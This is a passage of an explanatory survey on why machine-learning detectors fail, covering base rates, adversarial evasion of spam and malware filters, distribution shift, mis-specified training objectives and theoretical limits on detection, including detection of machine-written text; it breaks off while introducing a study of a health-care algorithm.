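# How Machine-Learning Detectors Fail: Adversarial Inputs, Distribution Shift, Wrong Objectives and Side Effects

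## How a learned detector works and how its errors are counted

A learned detector is a computer model that picks out rare cases, such as malware among email attachments, sepsis among hospital patients or tumours in scans. Engineers collect past examples with known answers, called labels, and a training program adjusts the model's output to match those labels as closely as possible, so nobody writes the rules that separate a target from a harmless case. The trained model gives each new input a score, and a high enough score raises an alarm.

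A detector can fail because an attacker crafts an input to fool it, because the data it receives in use no longer resembles its training data, or because its training rewarded the wrong thing. Even a detector that finds what its makers wanted can do harm, for instance by raising so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. The same few error counts describe most of these failures, but the counts are easy to misread.

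### From attachment to alarm

Suppose a PDF invoice arrives at a company's mail server. Software first turns the file into a list of numbers, called its features. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) describes this step for Office documents. An analyser for the file type parses the document, looks for common attack patterns, extracts macros (small embedded programs), undoes any disguising of their code, and passes the resulting features to a neural network.

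*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3.2 million files for malware research, shows what such features look like. It represents a PDF as 696 numbers that record its size, its first four bytes, how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, and which of 76 telltale strings and text patterns appear. It represents a Windows program as 2,568 numbers, because the program's headers and digital signatures provide more to measure.

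The model turns those numbers into a score. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a program that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Every tree runs the file's features through a series of tests and contributes a number, and the sum gives a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold in advance, say 0.9, after weighing the harm of a missed target against that of a false alarm. If the invoice scores 0.97, the detector flags it, and the mail system blocks it, quarantines it or sends it to an analyst. In Gmail, the neural network's result was only one of several used in the final decision to block, so the errors users saw came from the whole chain, not from one model.

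Joyce and colleagues labelled the 3.2 million files automatically, using VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and harmless if none did on a new scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded the files in between. The label is therefore a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, which is whether the file is actually malicious. The test also leaves out ambiguous files that a real mail server has to handle.

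### The four measures

The true-positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real targets that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. When Joyce and colleagues set their model's threshold to allow a false-positive rate of 1%, its true-positive rate was 94.48%.

To judge how far to trust an alarm, an analyst needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged inputs that are real targets, such as malicious files. Neither rate measures this. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious files that are flagged. People often confuse it with the positive predictive value, and for rare targets the two can differ by a factor of ten or more.

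The last measure, AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The *EMBER2024* model had an AUROC above 0.99.

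A detector with an AUROC that high can still perform poorly in practice, because the area includes thresholds that nobody would use. Many malware tasks require a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which covers only the far left edge of the plot. Joyce and colleagues also tested their model on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had at first missed, mixed with the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test. AUROC fell only to 0.954, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. That larger fall was partly because the files were harder to classify and partly because malware made up only about 2% of this test, compared with half of the ordinary one. A lower share of malware reduces the positive predictive value even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

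### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are real targets. For example, a detector might scan 1,000,000 files, of which 0.1% are malicious, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, close to the *EMBER2024* result.

- There are 1,000 malicious files. The detector flags 950 and misses 50.
- There are 999,000 harmless files. The detector flags 1% of them, which is 9,990.
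- Altogether it raises 10,940 alarms, and 950 of them are right. The positive predictive value is 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%.

The detector errs on only one harmless file in a hundred, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false because harmless files outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. Even catching all 1,000 malicious files at the same false-positive rate would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9.1%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the detector's usefulness, since it classifies 99.0% of files correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

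With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

positive predictive value = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Half the alarms are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal, that is, when *f* = *bt* / (1 − *b*). Here that gives 950 / 999,000, or about 0.095%. For even half the alarms to be correct, the operator would need to cut the false-positive rate roughly tenfold without losing sensitivity.

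The formula is Bayes' theorem, and doctors had long known the puzzle from medical tests. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied it to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. Several systems whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate rather than measured it, but the conclusion holds for any plausible value.

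The security company Barracuda analysed more than 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and identified 0.15% of PDF attachments as malicious, against 10.48% of HTML attachments (web pages sent as files). These base rates rely on Barracuda's own verdicts and leave out any malicious attachments its tools missed. They do show that 0.1% is a realistic figure for common file types, and that the same detector can be excellent on one kind of attachment and frustrating on another. The table applies the same 95% and 1% rates throughout.

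| Setting | Base rate | Share of alarms that are right | False-positive rate at which half would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of Joyce and colleagues | 50% | 99% | 95% |
| HTML attachments, Barracuda | 10.48% | 92% | 11% |
| PDF attachments, Barracuda | 0.15% | 12% | 0.14% |
| Worked example | 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| Log records, Axelsson | 0.002% | 0.19% | 0.0019% |

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 10% ignored the base rate when interpreting their results. Of the papers' authors who answered a survey, 77% agreed that this mistake is frequent in the field.

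### Three sources of failure

So far the two error rates have stayed fixed. In use they move, and there are three main reasons.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately changed to make the detector misjudge it, without changing what it really is. Altered malware still runs, for example, and an altered fake login page still collects passwords. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a case involving a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 that the image model had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image, without using sophisticated mathematics.

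What a reported attack means depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and watch the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, but Arp and colleagues advise researchers to test against white-box attacks where possible, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. White-box results describe the worst case and do not predict what ordinary criminals will manage.

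A wrong objective is a fault in what training rewards: the label, the data, or the loss function (the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training). Arp and colleagues trained a detector on harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store. The model had partly learned where an app came from, which predicted the label in that collection but is little evidence of whether an app is malicious.

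Distribution shift is any difference between a detector's training data and the data it is used on. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time. A detector trained in one hospital and used in another encounters shift from the first day. Distribution shift comes in three kinds, which *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) defines for malware.

**A change in inputs.** Some features become more or less common. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers who buy differently from season to season while fraudsters carry on as before. In probability notation, p(*x*) changes, where *x* is the features. The right answer for any given purchase stays the same, but the detector receives more purchases of a kind it may have learned poorly.

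**A change in base rate** means that targets become more or less frequent, so p(*y*) changes, where *y* is the label. If malicious and harmless files each look as they did before, the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same and only the positive predictive value changes. Barracuda's *The rising threat of email attachments* (2025) put the malicious share of HTML attachments at 23%, more than double the figure for January 2026. If the company counted the same way both times, the share of correct alarms from the detector in the table would have fallen from 97% to 92% without any change in the model.

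**What counts as a target can change.** The same features then call for a different answer, so p(*y*|*x*) changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In malware detection, Barbero and colleagues describe a new family of malicious apps whose recorded features match those of harmless ones.

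An operator can keep the model and move its threshold when only the base rate has changed, but a change in what counts as a target makes some of the old labels wrong, so the model needs new ones.

Real cases usually involve more than one kind of failure. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that criminals who send QR codes leading to phishing sites moved towards Word documents in spring 2026. PDFs carried 79% of these attacks in April and 58% in June, when Word files carried 40%. This changed the mix of inputs, and probably also the odds that a Word file containing a QR code was malicious. If the criminals switched to evade filters, the emails were also adversarial inputs.

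Security researchers tend to call every kind of shift "concept drift", because they can rarely tell from a limited sample how much error each kind causes. Statisticians reserve the term for a change in p(*y*|*x*). *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) uses the term broadly too, but it also estimated changes in inputs and changes in the meaning of features separately for two collections of Android apps. It found that both kinds of change grew over the first year of testing.

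### Side effects

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the phrase "negative side effects" for what happens when a designer specifies an objective that covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment. Their example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster and its objective gives the vase no value. They were thinking mainly of agents that take actions, and thought that systems which only give people recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm.

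A detector's effects pass through the people and machines that respond to its flags. A side effect of a detector is any consequence of running it that its training objective does not count, such as analysts learning to ignore alarms, a genuine invoice getting stuck in quarantine, or a person coming under suspicion because of a false flag. This definition is wider than the one Amodei and colleagues used in 2016, though they came close to it when they remarked that the real concern behind side effects is harm to the interests of others. They also classed side effects as one form of wrong objective, whereas here the two are separate. For example, a tumour detector that has learned to recognise the scanner has a wrong objective, while needless surgery is a side effect of a detector that correctly finds tumours too slow-growing ever to cause illness.

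### Kinds of evidence

Knowledge of these failures depends heavily on how they are studied. Mathematicians prove limits that hold for every detector under stated assumptions, which real data may not meet. Experimenters attack a detector, or run it on data from later years and other places, and can count every error because they have the labels. Companies and hospitals record what a detector flags in daily use but often never learn what it missed. Randomised trials compare outcomes for people with and without the detector. Surveys and incident records capture what practitioners noticed and chose to report. Investigators reconstruct individual cases of harm, usually without knowing how many similar cases there were.

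These sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. If half the files in a benchmark are malicious, 99% of a detector's alarms can be right, even though analysts using the same detector on ordinary email find that nine in ten of its alarms are wrong. A hospital trial can find that an accurate sepsis alarm made no difference to survival because the nurses had already noticed the patients it flagged. Laboratory results dominate the security literature. Arp and colleagues found that more than half of the 30 papers they examined relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still refers researchers to their list of pitfalls before they design an experiment.

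## Mathematical results on the limits of detection

A theorem can cover every detector that anyone could build, even with unlimited training data, while a test covers only one detector on one set of data. But the theorem applies only when its assumptions hold. Most of the theory on detectors concerns an opponent who alters inputs, and it began with work on spam detection.

### Detection as a game

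Spammers change their emails in response to the filter, whereas seasonal shopping habits change whether or not a bank runs a fraud detector. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that methods for tracking drift do not let the change depend on the classifier. The paper modelled detection as a game between the classifier and an adversary. The adversary's payoff rises when a malicious input gets through and falls with each feature it alters. The classifier's payoff rises with correct verdicts and falls with errors, and it falls further for blocking legitimate mail than for letting spam through.

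The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a score for how strongly it suggests spam, adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and sends the message unaltered if those changes cost more than a delivered message is worth. For each message that looks legitimate, the filter can then add up the probabilities of the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, and use the result to decide again.

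Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to about 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The filter that worked backwards missed 93 and raised no false alarms.

That recovery depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, the spammer believes the filter is still the ordinary one, and nobody has tampered with the training data. The paper also proves that a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, exists when each alteration costs either one unit or an infinite amount. Computing it requires the probability of every possible input, which neither side has in practice. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, neither settled on a strategy. Words that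 the spammer borrowed from legitimate mail soon stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again. An error rate measured against such an opponent therefore applies only to the round in which it was measured.

### The price of finding a way through

Real spammers rarely know the filter's internals. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed that the attacker has only one blocked message, one accepted message and the ability to submit test messages and see the verdicts. They asked how many tests the attacker needs to find an accepted message that suits their purpose almost as well as the best one the filter would accept.

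Attackers can learn to evade linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold, by testing inputs. Suppose the features are continuous numbers. The attacker changes a blocked input into an accepted one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips, which shows that the last feature changed affects the verdict. Starting from an input close to the threshold, the attacker then varies each other feature until the verdict flips again, which reveals that feature's relative weight. The easiest disguise changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the difficulty of changing it. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features.

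Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder to learn. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The attacker can search for a message with fewer changes without knowing this. Starting from the accepted message, the attacker undoes one change at a time, or replaces two changes with one, and keeps each step that the detector still accepts. Lowd and Meek proved that if the attacker weighs all changes equally, this search ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

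They tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the attacker typically needed 12 word changes and about 10,000 test messages against one type of filter, and 34 changes and 25,000 messages against naive Bayes. Across all the word lists they tried, the attack failed to find a starting point in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other type.

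The theorems assume that the filter never changes and answers unlimited queries, but an operator can change the filter and limit its answers. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed systems with millions of users. Their attacks seldom worked at the first attempt, even though they had full access to the code and models. They recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, which would make 10,000 tests much harder to run. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still work after the filter is retrained.

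### Robust error

Both of these models charge the attacker for each change. Later theory, mostly about images, usually sets a hard limit instead: every change within an allowed set is free and every other change is impossible. Robust error is then the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong answer. In symbols, with *f* for the classifier, *x* for an input, *y* for its true label and Δ for the set of allowed changes δ, it is

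robust error = E[ max over δ in Δ of **1**{*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*} ],

where **1**{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E averages over inputs.

A classifier's robust error, its error rate when an attacker may change inputs within set limits, is never lower than its ordinary error, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. If a classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong and an attacker could push another 30% across the boundary, its robust error is 35%.

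These results depend on which inputs the attacker is allowed to use. A common rule lets the attacker change each pixel of an image by at most a small amount ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that few real attackers face such a limit. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want the stream to evade detection and don't mind the changes. A malware author can submit any file that still does its job. Evtimov and colleagues came to the same view through work on deployed systems, and concluded that no known defence gave guarantees against the most likely attacks.

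This criticism weakens claims that a classifier is robust more than it weakens proofs that robustness is impossible. A classifier with a low robust error for tiny pixel changes may still fail on a cropped video. But a theorem that rules out robustness to small changes also rules out robustness to any attacker who can make those changes and others.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and −*y* otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean η*y*, where η is tiny.

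When η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of 10,000 weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the reliable one is therefore more accurate on ordinary data.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η (0.06 here) can move each weak feature's mean from η*y* to −η*y*, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. This lowers the averaging classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. A shift of 0.06 can't change the sign of the reliable feature, which is +1 or −1.

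The theorem covers every possible classifier, and for *p* = 95% the reasoning goes as follows.

- On ordinary data the weak features together indicate the true label. The reliable feature contradicts them in 5% of inputs, and a classifier that sides with it there makes a mistake.
- A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford mistakes on only 1% of inputs, so it can side with the reliable feature in at most a fifth of those contradictory cases.
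- Under attack the weak features indicate the wrong label, and the reliable feature contradicts them in 95% of inputs. These look just like the contradictory inputs in ordinary data, so the classifier again sides with the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time, and now it is right when it does.
- A fifth of 95% is 19%.

In the other 5% of attacked inputs, both kinds of feature indicate the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by contradicting both, and it would then lose far more accuracy on ordinary data than it gained under attack. In general, a classifier with ordinary error of at most *e* has accuracy under attack of at most *ep* / (1 − *p*). Accepting 4% ordinary error raises this limit from 19% to 76%. At 5% error the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it.

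More training data would not help, because the argument holds even if the classifier knows the distribution perfectly. The training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear method achieves above 99% accuracy on ordinary data and below 1% under attack, while adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs, achieves *p* on both.

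Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that their model partly assumes the conflict between accuracy and robustness, since it contains no feature that predicts the label almost perfectly and is also hard for an attacker to change. Real data might contain such a feature. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) gives examples in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but every simple classifier is fragile, and the robust one may have to be exponentially more complex. A richer class of models could remove the conflict in those cases, but no classifier could avoid it in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. An engineer who sees accuracy fall after adversarial training cannot tell from that alone which case applies.

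### Fragile features that predict the label

The weak features in that model are easy to manipulate, but they carry real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), argues that ordinary image collections are full of such features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change to the input. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Training for ordinary accuracy rewards both kinds, so a model learns both.

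Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained model mistook it for another, randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, a typical result looks like a dog labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps identify real cats.

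Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, offered the partly different explanation that the alterations might also have contained faint traces of robust features. He estimated that these traces accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. To guard against this, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version of the original experiment in which they replaced each class with another by a fixed rule, so that the robust features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still reached 43.7% accuracy.

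Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can also exploit plain defects in a single model. He built alterations that fooled the model they targeted 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained model only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the freshly trained model 52.1% of the time. A model trained on his altered, relabelled pictures learned almost nothing about real photographs. In another example, which had no fragile features, the task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple robust solution exists, but a network that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a tiny alteration.

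In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that repairing defects will not be enough as long as some do. Someone building a detector can remove a defect without losing accuracy, but if an attack exploits real information, they must either give up that information or remain exposed to the attack.

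Researchers still disagree about how real the information in fragile features is. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested these features with three training methods that learn from unlabeled images. Models trained only on fragile features kept as little as 31% of the accuracy reached with normal CIFAR-10 images, while models trained on robust features kept at least 79%. The researchers concluded that fragile features are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training than to real features.

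Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attributed adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can shift many overlapping features at once so that the interference adds up. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of overlap.

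The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store, so they overlap less. On artificial data whose fragile features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

Fragile features also differ from the web address of Google's store that Arp and colleagues' malware detector had learned, which stops being a useful clue once apps come from somewhere else. A fragile feature keeps working on new data until somebody tampers with it, so a test on new, untampered data will not expose it. The evidence so far comes mainly from images, and it is uncertain how far it applies to files or emails.

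### Checking for tampering instead

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a defender who cannot classify altered inputs correctly will not find it much easier to detect them. He considered models that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Such a model is robust on an input if it labels the unaltered version correctly and, for every version within a distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, so a model cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

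One can turn any such model into a classifier that never rejects an input and is just as robust to changes of up to ε/2. If the model labels an input, the new classifier uses that label. If the model rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one the model accepts, and uses the model's label for that one.

The proof has two steps. First, the attacker moved the input by at most ε/2, so the original lies within the search area, and the model accepts it. Second, anything else in the search area is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the model never accepts an input and mislabels it, so whatever the search finds has the right label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

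The converse also holds. If a classifier is robust up to ε/2, modifying it to reject any input with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2 makes it robust up to ε.

"Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them" shows how to turn a robust detector of alterations of size ε into a classifier that is robust to alterations of size ε/2. The title includes "nearly" because the search this requires would take far too long for a neural network. But the construction needs no extra training data, and researchers knew of no way to turn extra computing time into robustness. A claim to detect alterations of size ε should therefore be as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under alterations of size ε/2. Tramèr used this result to check the plausibility of 14 published detection methods, and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than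 any known. Tests carried out after publication had already broken many of those methods completely.

The theorem also extends the earlier conflict between accuracy and robustness to classifiers that can reject inputs. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% accuracy cannot exceed the 19% ceiling by rejecting inputs if the attacker may shift features by 4η instead of 2η. The result does not rule out a fast check for tampering where every robust classifier would be too slow to run. It also assumes that the defence judges the input alone, so it does not apply to a mail system that also considers the sender's history.

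### What can be promised about changed data

The best-known guarantee for distribution shift involves no attacker. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compared a model's error on the "source" data it was trained on with its error on the "target" data it meets later. ("Target" here means the new data, not the rare cases a detector looks for.) For a yes-or-no classifier they proved that

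target error ≤ source error + divergence + best joint error.

The divergence measures how much the old and new inputs differ in ways that the kind of model in use can detect. Any two models of that kind disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones, and the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. The best joint error is the lowest sum of error on the old inputs and error on the new inputs that any single model of that kind could achieve.

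The proof compares the detector with a reference model, the model with the lowest joint error. On the new data, the detector's error is at most the reference model's error plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree. That share exceeds their disagreement on the old data by at most the divergence. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on the old data is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these up gives the bound. If the detector's error on the old data is 2%, the divergence is 6% and the lowest joint error is 3%, the detector's error on the new data is at most 11%.

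An operator can measure the source error with the old labels and estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, but the best joint error also depends on the right answers for the new data. Suppose that a hospital's X-rays look the same as last year's, but doctors now give a different diagnosis for 10% of them. The divergence is zero, but any model must be wrong about each of those images in one year or the other, so the best joint error is at least 10%. The unlabelled images would be identical if no diagnosis had changed, so no calculation on them can tell the two situations apart. An operator with enough new labels to do so can measure the detector's error directly.

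The bound is also less informative when targets are rare, because it limits total error, which stays low even for a detector that never flags anything. It treats the new data as fixed, whereas spammers respond to the filter. Research on performative prediction covers models whose predictions change what they predict. A large divergence does not prove that a detector will fail, since the bound is only an upper limit on error.

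### Telling machine-written text from human writing

Even without tampering or shift, detection has a limit when targets and harmless cases look alike. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, made this precise for text written by language models. Their measure of similarity is the total variation distance, TV. For any set of possible texts, compare the probability that a machine's text falls in it with the probability that a human's does. TV is the largest such difference, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. They proved that every detector satisfies

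AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The texts that a detector flags at a given threshold form one such set, so the detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The ROC curve therefore lies on or below a line that starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees and flattens out at 1. The area under that line is the right-hand side of the formula.

If TV is 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector limited to a false-positive rate of 1% would catch at most 21% of machine-written texts. The maximum AUROC rises quickly as the distributions separate, to 0.875 at a TV of 0.5 and 0.995 at 0.9. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV will shrink as language models imitate people better, but the theorem does not establish how small TV is for any real model. Test results can also set a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 90% of machine texts at a false-positive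 rate of 5%, TV is at least 0.85 for the texts in that test.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the bound but argues that it applies to everything the detector sees at once. If the detector sees several texts from the same source, the bound depends on the TV between whole collections, which approaches 1 as the collections grow. Suppose that 60% of a model's texts and 40% of human texts have some trait, so that the TV is at least 0.2. A single text is weak evidence of its source, but a collection of 200 independent texts would contain about 120 with the trait if the model wrote them and about 80 if people did. A detector that flags collections with more than 100 such texts would wrongly flag less than 1% of human collections and miss less than 1% of the model's. A longer text can help in the same way if its sentences provide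 new evidence.

The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many. If TV were zero, no number would be enough. The samples must also come from one source and be reasonably independent, which the sentences of a single essay are not. A platform with hundreds of posts from one automated account may meet these conditions, but a teacher with one short essay, perhaps partly rewritten by the student, probably does not.

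## Studies of what detectors were really trained to find

Theorems about detection assume that the right answer for each input is already defined. In practice, someone has to decide what counts as right and express it in a form a training program can use. Researchers who analyzed trained detectors have often found that training rewarded something other than what the designers wanted.

### Assembling an objective

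Suppose a hospital wants a detector for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its engineers first choose a target. They could look for patients who have sepsis now, patients who will develop it within six hours, or patients whose sepsis the doctors would otherwise miss, and each choice picks out different people. Then they need to label past patients. Records rarely state when sepsis began, so the engineers use something the records do contain, such as a diagnosis code or a laboratory value. Finally they choose a loss function, decide how much each kind of mistake should count, and set a threshold. d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, point out that data scientists spend most of their time on somewhat subjective decisions rather than on fitting the model. These decisions include what to predict, which data to sample and how to turn scores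 into actions.

Log loss is a common loss function. If the model gives an input the probability *p* of being a target, the loss is −ln *p* when the input is a target and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is harmless. For a real target, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average loss is lowest when each output equals the actual share of targets among inputs of that kind, so a well-trained model's score can serve as an estimated probability.

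Plain accuracy is a bad objective when targets are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 scanned files, a detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate than one that caught 950 of the 1,000 malicious files. But if a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the silent detector's 1,000 misses do as much harm as 50,000 false alarms, while the other detector's 50 misses and 9,990 false alarms do as much harm as 12,490.

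### The cost rule

The same reasoning gives the best threshold. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that an input is a target. Flagging the input costs (1 − *p*)c_FP on average, and ignoring it costs *p*c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*)c_FP < *p*c_FN, which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an input is a 1/51 chance that it is harmful, or about 2%. At that threshold, 50 in 51 inputs are harmless, but flagging them all is no worse than ignoring them all. An operator who follows the rule therefore accepts many false alarms on purpose.

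Engineers can instead apply the 50-to-1 weighting during training by multiplying the loss on every real target by 50. An input whose true probability of being a target is *q* then gets the score 50*q* / (50*q* + 1 − *q*), which reaches one half when *q* is 1/51, or about 2%. A 50% threshold on these scores therefore flags the same inputs as a 2% threshold on ordinary scores. Someone who weights the loss and also lowers the threshold to 2% applies the weighting twice and flags everything with a probability above 0.04%.

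The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and often they are not. Many training sets contain a far higher proportion of targets than the data the detector is used on. If half the training files are malicious, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a file is malicious. Where only 0.1% of files are malicious, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%, and under the 2% rule the detector should let the file through.

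The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. A nurse's fiftieth false alarm of the day may do more harm than the first, because by then the nurse has stopped reading the alarms. Operators who cannot quantify the harm of mistakes can limit the false-positive rate instead, and some statistical methods guarantee such a limit.

### Health spending in place of illness

Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that estimates the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's results, but this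 team also had the algorithm's inputs and knew its training label.

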